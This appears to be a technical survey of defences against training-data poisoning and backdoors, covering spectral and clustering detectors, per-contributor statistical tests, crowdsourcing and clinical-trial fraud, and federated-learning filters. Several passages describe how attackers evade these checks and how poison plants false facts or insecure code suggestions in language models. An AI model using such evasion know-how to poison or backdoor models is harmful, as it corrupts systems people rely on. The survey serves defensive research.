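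Researchers usually test spectral signatures and activation clustering as separate defences. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines them into one score. Tamang used PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia, and CIFAR-10 for comparison. He added a white square to 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training images and changed their labels to a target class ("normal" for the X-rays). Each setting, including a control with no poison, had five training runs, for a total of forty.

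The program converts each image's spectral score into a percentile rank within its class, from 0 to 1. It also splits each class in two with k-means and gives images in the smaller cluster a flag of 1 if that cluster contains at most 35 percent of the class. Tamang added this limit because k-means always produces a smaller cluster, so without it the program would flag part of every clean class. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag.

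The table gives the share of poisoned images that clustering caught and the AUROC of the spectral and fused scores. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The "best possible" column, which follows from the study's design, is the AUROC the spectral ranks would have if every poisoned image ranked above every clean image in the target class.

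| Data and poison rate | Poison in target class | Caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Best possible | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.963 |
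| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the fused score was better than the spectral score alone at every rate. The "best possible" figures suggest that this was because clustering identified which class contained the poison. Spectral signatures had already ranked the images within that class almost perfectly, but percentile ranks also give high scores to the most unusual images in a clean class. Tamang did not establish that fusion was better than clustering alone.

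A stricter rule, which flags an image only if it belongs to a flagged cluster and ranks in the top 10 percent of its class, missed many poisoned images. In one X-ray run with 5 percent poison, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. The stricter rule caught 145, the most it could flag in a class of 1,449 images.

Clustering raised no false alarms in the five clean X-ray runs. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged nothing in three runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang has no explanation for these false alarms. Either number could come from a single class of 5,000 images whose smaller cluster fell below the guard's limit of 1,750. Chen and colleagues had seen clean classes split 30 to 70, and in a class of 5,000 the smaller cluster would then also fall below this limit.

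At 10 percent poison on CIFAR-10, both methods failed, although the backdoor worked on 97 percent of test images. The 5,000 poisoned images made up half of the target class, so if k-means separated them correctly, neither cluster was small enough to flag. Tamang considers this explanation plausible but did not inspect the clusters, and lists the failure of the spectral score as unexplained. The spectral score probably failed because it uses squared distance from the class average. When half of a class is poison, the average lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both are equally far from it. Tran and colleagues' proof assumes a poisoned fraction below one half for the same reason.

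A fixed guard therefore has to be loose enough to flag a large attack but tight enough not to flag natural splits. This is harder for rare classes, because an attacker needs fewer examples to make up half of the class.

### Clean classes flagged and good data discarded

More classes mean more chances for a false alarm. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested several defences against three kinds of backdoor, using 20 categories of photographs and 43 categories of German traffic signs. One defence was activation clustering with a silhouette threshold of 0.10, the lowest Chen and colleagues had suggested. It flagged 38 to 40 percent of the clean photograph classes and 60 to 62 percent of the clean sign classes, or about 25 false alarms per traffic-sign model, but caught only about half of the poisoned photograph classes. With the threshold raised to 0.15, it missed nearly every poisoned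 class and still flagged about 19 percent of the clean sign classes.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar overlap, with many sets of clean images having higher silhouette scores than sets that included images with triggers. Neither comparison shows how well exclusionary reclassification, the test Chen and colleagues preferred, would have worked. It might have cleared many of the 25 sign classes, but it would have required training a new model for each one.

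SCAn was much better at identifying poisoned classes than at deciding which examples to remove. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it found between 83 and 100 percent of poisoned classes and flagged 4 to 7 percent of clean ones. But on the traffic signs, it marked only about a third of the poisoned images for removal, along with half of the clean images in the same class.

Spectral signatures also left most of the poison in place. Each photograph class had 800 clean and 400 poisoned images, and Wang and colleagues removed the 180 highest-scoring images (15 percent), so even a perfect ranking would have missed more than half of the poison. In practice, they removed between 0 and 174 poisoned images per class. After retraining, the backdoor still worked on at least 54 percent of the test images with the trigger. The poor result was therefore due to the removal limit in some classes and the ranking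 in others.

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) reports how much training data an operator must discard to remove poison that makes code-completion models suggest insecure code. For most of the attacks, discarding the 2 percent of files with the highest spectral scores removed more than half of the poison, and discarding about 3 percent removed four-fifths. Removing all of it meant discarding about 4 percent of the data for some attacks, but 85 percent for one.

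An attack that let the attacker choose the insecure code after training was even harder to filter. Removing four-fifths of the poison required discarding roughly two-thirds of the training data, and removing all the poison required discarding 99.99 percent. This attack also needed much more poison to work well and succeeded reliably only in a restricted setting. Rubel and colleagues therefore saw no practical use for it on the small models they tested, though they expected that it might be more useful on larger ones.

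### Poison that looks typical of its class

All of these methods assume that poisoning leaves some visible gap between the feature vectors of poisoned and clean examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose labels looked correct and whose features overlapped with those of the target class. Each target class contained 100 poisoned images, and the defender knew which class was poisoned. The filter selected 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none were poisoned. In the best case, it found almost half of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15, so the poisoned images in most pairs must have been more typical, by this measure, than many of the clean ones.

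The 2021 overview of backdoor attacks reports that even a visible trigger, a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images, can leave poisoned and honest feature vectors too close for clustering to separate. Tran and colleagues had earlier used spectral signatures to remove most single-pixel poison from the same dataset. The two findings are compatible because a small group can increase a class's variance in one direction without forming a distinct cluster. One defence's success against a trigger is therefore little evidence of how another defence would perform.

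*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits spectral signatures for models of code, where every attack tested succeeded every time, even with 1 percent poison. Wang and colleagues designed PiDAn for poison that overlaps with clean data. It assumes that the two groups vary along different directions even when they occupy the same region, so it removes a class's main directions of variation from each feature vector and examines what is left. An optimisation then gives each example a weight, and the weights in a poisoned class should fall into two groups.

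PiDAn marked at least 95 percent of the poisoned images in every test, including those with hidden triggers. It also marked 3 to 4 percent of the clean photographs and 12 to 13 percent of the clean traffic signs in the poisoned classes. Like SCAn, it needs some clean data. When there was only one poisoned image for every twenty clean ones, the score fell below the alarm threshold. The backdoor was weaker then, but it still worked on 65 percent of the photographs and 80 percent of the traffic signs.

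## Measuring whether outliers come from a few participants

Filters that judge examples one at a time can miss all the poison if each poisoned example looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomalous-text detectors on instructions and responses that contributors supplied to train a language model. Poison made up 2 percent of the examples, and each detector flagged the 2 percent it scored as most unusual. In most configurations, none of the flagged examples were poison.

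A monitor that knows who sent each example can add up the evidence against each participant. One odd example means little, but thirty from the same account are hard to attribute to chance. This works only if poisoned examples cluster by source. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that they usually do, because compromising every source would take an attacker too much time and money. Poisoned examples are therefore likely to share an account, a device, a version of firmware (a device's built-in software) or a time of submission. The monitor has to group examples by an attribute the attacker can't easily change. For example, someone who misreports card transactions to corrupt a fraud detector can alter the details of a purchase, but not the account that pays for it.

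*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for keeping each source's data separate, and Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, measured the practical benefit. They divided a set of handwritten digits among ten simulated contributors, 40 percent of them malicious, and compared giving less weight to suspicious examples with giving less weight to suspicious contributors. When the wrong labels were obvious, weighting examples improved the results by 57.5 percent and weighting contributors improved them by 74.3 percent. When all the wrong labels were easy to confuse with the right ones, the improvements were 16.7 and 87.8 percent. However, the test had only ten contributors, so there was plenty of evidence about each one.

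### How to measure concentration

Suppose that participant i sends nᵢ examples, of which mᵢ are outliers by one of the checks on features, and that the batch contains M outliers in total. If m₍₁₎ is the largest number from any participant, m₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, the share that comes from the top k participants is

Sₖ = (m₍₁₎ + m₍₂₎ + … + m₍ₖ₎) / M

Suppose a filter flags 60 of the hundred false Bs in the ten-class batch and 1 percent of the 9,900 honest examples, for a total of 159 outliers. The two attackers sent 60 of them, so S₂ is 38 percent. If the 159 outliers were scattered at random, the top two participants would typically have seven or eight between them, or about 5 percent. This is a better baseline than the attackers' 1 percent share of the data, because S₂ always counts the two participants with the most outliers.

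A permutation test finds the right baseline for any batch. A program shuffles the participants' names among the examples, so that each participant keeps the same number of examples but not the same ones, and calculates Sₖ again. After R shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles in which Sₖ is at least as large as in the real data) / (R + 1)

With 999 shuffles, it is very unlikely that any would reach 38 percent, so p would be 0.001. The monitor has to choose k in advance or correct for trying several values. If some classes naturally contain more outliers than others, the program should shuffle names only within each class. Otherwise, a participant who sends mostly examples of a varied class will look suspicious.

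The permutation test shows whether the outliers are concentrated, and a binomial test can identify the participants responsible. If a fraction r of honest examples are outliers, the chance that an honest participant has at least mᵢ of them is

pᵢ = Σ C(nᵢ, m) rᵐ (1 − r)ⁿⁱ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = mᵢ to nᵢ

where C(nᵢ, m) is the number of ways to choose m examples out of nᵢ. With 200 participants, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025. If r is 1 percent, a participant with five outliers among 50 examples has a p-value of 0.00015 and triggers an alarm. One with four has a p-value of 0.0016 and does not. The attackers have about 30 each. The monitor should estimate r from earlier rounds, because the attackers' own outliers raise the rate in the current batch to 1.6 percent.

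Unlike simple rankings, this test corrects for differences in how many examples participants send. Suppose a hospital sends 5,000 examples and a newcomer sends two. The hospital should have about 50 outliers, so a ranking by number would put it above both attackers. If one of the newcomer's examples is an outlier, its rate is 50 percent, and a ranking by rate would put it just below the attackers. But an honest participant with two examples has at least one outlier about 2 percent of the time, which is far from significant among 200 participants.

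Very large participants need a further correction, because honest participants do not all have exactly the same outlier rate. If the hospital's rate were 2 percent, perhaps because it treats unusual patients, it would have about 100 outliers and a z of 7.1. The monitor can allow for this by estimating τ, the standard deviation of the true rates among honest participants, and using

zᵢ = (mᵢ / nᵢ − r) / √(r(1 − r) / nᵢ + τ²)

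If τ is half a percentage point, the hospital's z falls to 1.9. The results for participants with 50 examples hardly change, because chance variation in such small samples is much larger than τ.

### Counting labels by participant

The monitor can apply the same reasoning to labels, without an outlier filter. An honest participant in the example should send 5 Bs out of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.1. Each attacker sends 50 Bs, so z is about 21, compared with only 3.0 for the excess of Bs in the whole batch. Testing every combination of participant and class takes 2,000 tests, but an exact binomial test would still flag anyone who sent 16 or more Bs.

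An attacker with more accounts can stay below that limit. Ten accounts that each sent 15 Bs, ten more than expected, would add a hundred Bs to the batch without triggering an alarm. If the attacker instead sent one false B from each of 100 participants, the expected number of Bs from each would rise only from 5 to 5.9. That gives a z of 0.4, too low for any test of single participants to pick them out. The batch would still contain 1,090 Bs, so the test on the whole class would be as likely to raise an alarm as before.

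Grouping the data by a different attribute might recover the signal. If those 100 accounts, and no others, had all been opened in the same week, the group would have sent 590 Bs instead of 500, and z would be 4.2. At VirusTotal, grouping the files by submission time would have put many of the variants together. But the monitor has to think of the right attribute.

### Honest participants who stand out

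Clinical trials provide a real test of these methods, because many hospitals contribute data to one study and a few have invented theirs. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (De Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s with 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre was known to be fraudulent, but the analysts did not know which. They ran 838 tests on each centre with mixed-effects models, which allow for legitimate differences between centres much as τ does. They then combined each centre's p-values into a single score.

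Five centres had significant scores. The fraudulent one ranked second, with a p-value of 0.00007. The top-ranked centre was honest, and its data looked strange because its patients were older and had more diseases. Automatically removing the most suspicious participant would have discarded real data and left the fraudulent data in place.

The fraudulent centre's laboratory results and vital signs also varied suspiciously little, and it had reported no minor side effects. Its blood samples later turned out to be mixtures from a few individuals. A check that only counted extreme values could have missed the low variation, so a monitor should also look for participants whose data is too uniform.

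More data made the fraud easier to detect. The centre's score was not significant with 20 percent of its eventual data, but it was with 25 percent, which the centre had supplied by May 1991. The trial's own team did not begin a detailed statistical assessment of the centre until June 1992. But de Viron and colleagues worked with cleaned data, which may have made detection easier, and they warn that the method may fail if more than 20 percent of all the data is contaminated.

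In current clinical trials, a suspicious score leads to a review. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* describes software that creates a "risk signal" when a site crosses a threshold. The study team then closes the signal if it finds no real problem, or investigates further. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* cautions that differences between patients can explain differences between sites, and that some of the statistical methods are of limited use in small trials.

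Paid annotators present a similar problem, especially when questions have no single right answer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of finding spammers from their labels. It used a dataset on harmful language, with 19 known spammers among 123 annotators, and a survey of online workers, with 40 among 207. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, as the two attackers in the example do, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Removing more than about 5 percent of annotators moved the average labels further from the honest group's, even though 15 to 19 percent were spammers.

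A newer approach estimates each worker's reliability along with the right answers. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, apply it to comparisons between two items. The probability that worker s prefers item w to item l is

P(w over l) = σ(βₛ(r_w − r_l))

where r_w and r_l are the items' true scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reliability, βₛ, is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for one who systematically reverses the answers. The algorithm estimates the scores and reliabilities in turn until they settle, without a trusted set.

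Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two people in photographs was older. They added artificial spammers until these made up 44 percent of the workers. Their method and two similar ones held up best, while methods that ignored workers' reliability became much less accurate. In simulations, all the methods did worse when each worker made fewer comparisons.

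The answers alone don't show which group of workers is honest, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the probabilities the same. The model therefore works only if honest workers outweigh dishonest ones. It also uses a single reliability for each worker, which can't describe an attacker who answers truthfully on every topic except one.

### Retraining without one participant's data

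Another way to test a participant is to measure how their data affects the model. This idea came from research on spam filters, in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A defence called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) trains the model with and without a single example, and rejects the example if it makes the model worse. However, one example among thousands usually has very little effect, and RONI would need at least one training run for each of the 10,000 examples in the ten-class batch.

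Baracaldo and colleagues test all the data from one source together, which makes the source's effect easier to see and requires about one training run per source. Their first algorithm needs a trusted set. For each source, it trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source, then compares their accuracy on the trusted set. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, the algorithm permanently removes that source before testing the next one.

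The second algorithm works without trusted data. It randomly assigns half of each source's examples to a training set and half to an evaluation set. Again it trains two models, one with the source's data and one without, but it tests both on the evaluation set with that source's examples removed. Otherwise, an attacker could influence the test as well as the training.

Baracaldo and colleagues showed this with a simulation. They generated 200 honest points in two classes, with the true boundary at x = 0, then added 10 poisoned points at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all with the wrong label. The poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the poison only from the training set moved the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 percent because the better model's predictions didn't match the false labels still in the evaluation set. The algorithm would therefore have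 kept the bad source. Removing the source's data from both sets raised accuracy from 82 to 93 percent, and the algorithm correctly identified the source as poisoned.

They tested the first algorithm more thoroughly, comparing it with a calibrated version of RONI that had outperformed the original. In one experiment, two dishonest devices supplied 200 of 1,000 artificial training points. The algorithm needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect filtering. RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets. In a test distinguishing the digits 0 and 4, 90 trusted images were enough for a large improvement, but the training set had only 120 images.

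The next table shows accuracy, in percent, by number of examples from each device and proportion of compromised devices. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Removing sources | Perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1 | 50.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
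| 50 | 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 93.0 |

With 50 examples per device and 10 percent of devices compromised, removing sources was worse than doing nothing. A likely reason is that the algorithm removes a source if accuracy rises at all without it, which will sometimes happen by chance with an honest source. Each such mistake discards all of that source's data. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce these errors but could let weaker attacks through.

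Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that every device was either completely honest or completely dishonest. They left collusion between sources for future work, a serious gap because two attackers who send the same poisoned data can hide each other. When the algorithm removes one attacker's data, the other's may still cause most of the damage, so accuracy hardly changes. They designed the method for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so it could miss a backdoor.

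### Fake accounts and purchased reputations

Fake accounts are the most direct way to defeat a check on sources. They can also turn a defence that relies on agreement between sources to the attacker's advantage. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate language model on each source's data and keep behaviour that enough of the models share. In one test, they required support from three of four models. The combined system gave bad advice in 1 of 80 responses when one model had learned from bad medical advice, in 13 when two had, and in 36 when three had. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one actor posing as several sources can fake this support.

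The usual reply is to make accounts expensive and limit what each can contribute. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of manipulating Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. If an attack takes N actions and the site allows m per account, the total cost is

⌈N / m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + fixed cost

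where ⌈N / m⌉ is the number of accounts, rounded up. The fixed cost, about $440, pays for a program that recognises which chatbot wrote an answer. Without any defences, that is nearly the whole price. Requiring a phone number or social media profile raises the cost per account, and a CAPTCHA raises the cost per action. The paper suggests setting m from the behaviour of honest users, for example at their median number of actions.

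Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends similar caps for training data, or giving less weight to each additional example from the same user. He reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. But he notes that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create a black market in both, so an attacker's cost per account is the market price. Caps also push attackers to spread poison more thinly, which makes a concentration test less likely to find it.

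A cap also doesn't help much if one account can do serious harm within it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user could plant false facts in a language model using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, if the developer trained on that feedback.

Giving more weight to trusted participants creates an incentive to buy or fake a good reputation. Zahn and colleagues simulated attacks in which 40 percent of the attackers had better credentials than typical honest contributors. Their recommended weighting made results about 14 percent worse, on average, than ignoring credentials. A more cautious version, which uses credentials only if they correlate with a separate score based on the data, avoided this loss.

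A worker's reputation can be misleading even without fraud. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes how Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled Reddit posts. All of them had approval ratings of at least 98 percent and 1,000 completed tasks. Several prolific workers had kept these ratings while labelling without reading, because many employers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of poor reviews. The researchers compared each worker's labels with the majority label of the seven others who labelled the same post. They removed anyone who agreed less than 25 percent of the time, and later admitted only workers with at least 20 labels and 50 percent agreement.

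### Mixed contributions and forged records

An attacker can also hide bad examples among good ones. The leaderboard paper tested a detector that calculates how likely each user's votes would be if the user were honest, then compares the result with simulated honest users. It caught attackers who always voted for their chosen chatbot and otherwise voted at random. It failed when they followed the public ranking in all their other votes. The paper proposes publishing a slightly altered ranking so that attackers who copy it can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate.

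Keeping totals over many rounds can also expose a careful attacker. Suppose a participant in the ten-class example sends 45 honest examples and five false Bs each round. The expected number of Bs is 9.5 instead of 5, so z is only 2.1 in a typical round. After ten rounds, the participant will have sent about 95 Bs instead of 50, and z will be 6.7. To avoid this, the attacker has to send less poison or keep replacing accounts, which again costs money.

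All of these checks depend on accurate source records. If an attacker can change the name attached to each example, they can spread their poisoned examples across honest participants' names or make one of those participants look guilty. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a system called VAMP to prevent this. The creator of a dataset computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data or labels. The creator puts the hash in a manifest, a file describing the dataset, and signs the manifest with a private key. A public ledger records the manifest, and the company checks the signature and hash before training.

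The signature shows who vouched for the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data was accurate when it was signed. A participant, or anyone who steals the participant's key, can use that genuine key to sign false labels.

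## Applying the checks when data stays on participants' devices

In federated learning, participants, called clients, keep their examples on their own devices and send a company's server only changes to the model. Google trains word suggestions for its phone keyboard this way, and hospitals can train a shared model without exchanging patient records. This protects privacy, but the server can't count labels, look for unusual examples or send any to experts for relabelling, so it has to work from the changes to the model.

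### One round of training

Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, divide each round into three stages. The server selects some clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains a copy on its own data and returns the result. The server then combines the copies into the next global model. If G is the global model's list of parameters and Lᵢ is client i's trained copy, the client's update is Uᵢ = Lᵢ − G. The usual way to combine the updates of n clients is federated averaging:

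G′ = G + (1/n) Σᵢ Uᵢ

If the 200 participants in the ten-class example were clients, the server would receive 200 lists of parameter changes instead of 10,000 labelled examples. The hundred false Bs would still affect the model through two of those lists.

Participants who control the training software on their devices can also alter an update before sending it. Averaging divides each update by the number of clients, so an attacker with one client among 100 can multiply its update by 100 to cancel the division and almost replace the global model with their own. Clipping, which shrinks any update above a maximum size, prevents this but does not stop an attacker whose updates are of ordinary size.

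An attacker may be able to take part more often than honest clients. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) points out that Google's keyboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to WiFi. Most people's phones are in use during the day, so an attacker who keeps compromised phones plugged in could supply a larger share of the daytime updates.

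### How an update reveals labels

The last layer of a neural network has one output node for each class, with its own weights and its own bias, a constant that the node adds to the class's score. Training on an example labelled B raises the score for B and lowers the others. In a single training step over all of a client's data, with the standard loss function for classification, the change in the bias of class c is proportional to

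n_c − Σₓ p_c(x)

Here n_c is the number of the client's examples labelled c, and p_c(x) is the probability that the current model assigns to class c for input x. The sum is therefore the expected number of examples of class c under the model.

This compares claimed labels with predicted ones, as a company could do if it held the data. If the global model is already accurate, the difference is close to 5 − 5 = 0 for an honest client with five Bs, and it is also close to 0 for a specialist clinic whose 50 examples are all real Bs. For an attacker with 50 false Bs, it is close to 50. Early in training, when the model gives every class a probability of 10 percent, the clinic's difference is 45, so its update looks much like the attacker's. The formula is only a rough guide because clients usually take many steps before they send an update.

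Tolpegin and colleagues used the output weights to look for label flipping. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly among 50 simulated clients, five of which took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their examples of one class as another, such as dogs as cats. When 40 percent of clients did this, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent.

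To find the attackers, the server subtracts the global model from each client's model and keeps only the differences in parameters connected to the output node of the suspected source class (here, dogs). It collects these lists of differences over many rounds and rescales each parameter to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which the lists vary most, much as spectral signatures use the single direction of greatest variation. The server plots every update along those two directions. If the source class is unknown, the server repeats the procedure for all ten classes.

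The malicious updates formed a visibly separate group when 2, 4, 10 or 20 percent of clients were malicious. At 2 percent, the only attacker would have sent about 19 of the 950 updates in the plot. Collecting updates over many rounds therefore helps, as it does for repeated contributions of ordinary data. But the evidence consists of plots, with no cutoff, detection rate or false alarm rate. Dividing the data evenly also made the task easier, because honest clients differed only by chance.

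### Estimating how varied a client's labels are

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, designed a defence against backdoors for clients with different data. They reasoned that an attacker has to train heavily on the backdoor for it to survive averaging, so an unusually large share of the attacker's labels will belong to the target class. For each class, the server adds up the absolute changes in the output node's bias and weights. If Eᵢ is this total for class i, the normalised value is

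Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / Σⱼ Eⱼ²

Multiplying the whole update by a constant doesn't change Cᵢ, so an attacker can't disguise the pattern by scaling. For each client, the server then counts the classes whose Cᵢ is above a threshold. The threshold is the client's highest Cᵢ multiplied by 1 percent or 1/P, whichever is larger, where P is the number of classes. A client is suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count for all clients.

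With ten classes, the threshold is a tenth of the highest value. If an honest client's labels move all ten output nodes by similar amounts, all ten values exceed the threshold, so the client's count is 10, and the cutoff is 5. If an attacker's examples falsely labelled B move B's node nine times as far as the others, the other classes' values are only 1/81 of B's. Only B's value exceeds the threshold, so the attacker's count is 1. A specialist clinic could also have a count of 1 early in training.

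To reduce such mistakes, DeepSight groups clients that seem to have similar data and judges each group together. It uses three kinds of evidence: the values of Cᵢ, the directions in which the output biases changed, and the models' predictions on 20,000 random inputs. The server compares each client model's predictions with the global model's to see which classes the client's training made more likely, which requires no real examples. It rejects a whole group if at least a third of its members are suspicious, then clips the remaining updates to the median size and averages them.

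Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on models that predict the next word in Reddit posts and models that detect attacks on household devices. In the device experiments, it separated honest from malicious clients without error when up to 45 percent of clients were malicious. It did worse when poison made up less of each malicious client's data. At 8 or 10 percent poison, it missed 6 of 25 malicious clients, and at 5 percent it missed all of them. The backdoors still failed, because clipping and averaging were enough to suppress such weak attacks.

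Another experiment shows why DeepSight needs both filtering and clipping. The attacker tried to make the detector miss from one to 13 stages of an attack by Mirai, a program that takes over household devices. The table gives the percentage of malicious traffic that the detector classified as harmless.

| Stages hidden | No defence | Clipping only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
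| 2 | 80.3 | 56.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 13.9 | 30.4 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 43.9 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 1.1 |

Hiding more stages made the attacker's data more varied and harder to filter, but it required larger updates, and clipping shrank them. Attackers who left the output layer unchanged to avoid detection could not get the backdoor to work.

The word-prediction task suited DeepSight because honest Reddit users write many different words, whatever their topic. The method is less suitable when honest clients hold only one or two classes.

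### Too different or too similar

Other defences compare whole updates, and two of the best known use opposite definitions of suspicious. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, distrusts updates that are far from the others. If f is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects, the score of client i is

s(i) = Σ ‖Uᵢ − Uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Uᵢ

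The server uses only the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With 100 clients and f = 10, each score is the sum of 88 squared distances.

FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, distrusts updates that are too similar. It targets an attacker who runs many fake accounts, whose updates all push the model towards the same goal. Honest clients with different data should push it in different directions. The server measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two updates,

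cos(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) = (Uᵢ · Uⱼ) / (‖Uᵢ‖ ‖Uⱼ‖)

and gives less weight to clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction. An attacker with only one client can avoid this check, because no other update resembles its own.

Rieger and colleagues compared both methods with DeepSight and FLGuard. FLGuard, later renamed FLAME, rejects updates that point away from the majority. The Reddit test had 10 malicious clients out of 100 and uneven data, while the device test had 25 out of 100 and partly even data. The paper reports what fraction of rejected clients were malicious and what fraction of accepted clients were honest, so the number of honest clients rejected can be calculated.

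| Defence | Honest clients rejected, Reddit | Backdoor success, Reddit | Honest clients rejected, devices | Backdoor success, devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 90 of 90 | 100% | 75 of 75 | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 0 of 90 | 0% | 37 of 75 | 100% |
| FLGuard | 39 of 90 | 0% | 17 of 75 | 0% |
| DeepSight | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0 of 75 | 0% |

Krum failed completely in both tests because the single update it kept came from an attacker. This probably happened because the attackers all trained towards the same backdoor and kept their updates close to the global model, while honest updates were more scattered. FoolsGold worked perfectly on the Reddit data. In the device test, where many honest clients had similar data, it rejected half of the honest clients and let through 7 of the 25 attackers. An operator therefore has to know how much honest clients differ before choosing between Krum and FoolsGold.

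### False alarms when clients' data is uneven

Researchers usually simulate uneven client data with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. In one common version, each client draws its own class shares, and a single parameter, α, controls how uneven they are. With K classes, the average share is 1/K and its standard deviation is

√[(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1)]

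*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes data as nearly even when α is 100 or more and extremely skewed when α is 0.1 or less.

False alarms increase quickly in the ten-class example. The earlier test of each participant raised an alarm when 16 or more of their 50 examples belonged to one class. The next table applies that limit to 200 honest clients and assumes that the server can recover every client's label counts exactly, which is the best case for any method that infers labels from updates.

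| α | Standard deviation of a class's share | Expected false alarms among 200 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Even data | 0 points | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 points | 100 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 points | 162 |
| 0.1 | 21.2 points | 246 |

The last total exceeds 200 because one client can trigger alarms for several classes. The server could raise the limit to allow for honest variation, but this would also make attackers harder to detect. When α is 0.5, a client with 50 Bs has a z of about 7, compared with 21 for even data. When α is 0.1, about six of the 200 honest clients would hold examples of only one class, so their label counts would look just like those of the two attackers.

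FLGuard shows the same trend, rejecting 23 percent of honest clients on the partly even device data and 43 percent on the uneven Reddit data. The two tests also differed in task and in the proportion of attackers, so uneven data may not explain the whole increase. Even when rejecting so many clients stops the attack, the model learns less from people whose data is unusual.

Nguyen and colleagues report a more direct comparison, although their clients altered inputs to fool a trained model instead of poisoning its training. One detector's false alarm rate was 12.9 percent on even data and 15.7 percent on uneven data. A newer detector, which compared clients' outputs on a small reserved dataset, had rates of 0 and 0.3 percent. Its advantage depends on whether the reserved examples resemble the clients' real data.

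For label flipping when data is uneven, the review recommends checking updates against trusted examples only if those examples resemble the data the model will receive in use. Otherwise, it recommends limiting the influence of every update and setting filters to reject only extreme cases. It gives similar advice for backdoors, but adds that very uneven data may make trusted examples necessary.

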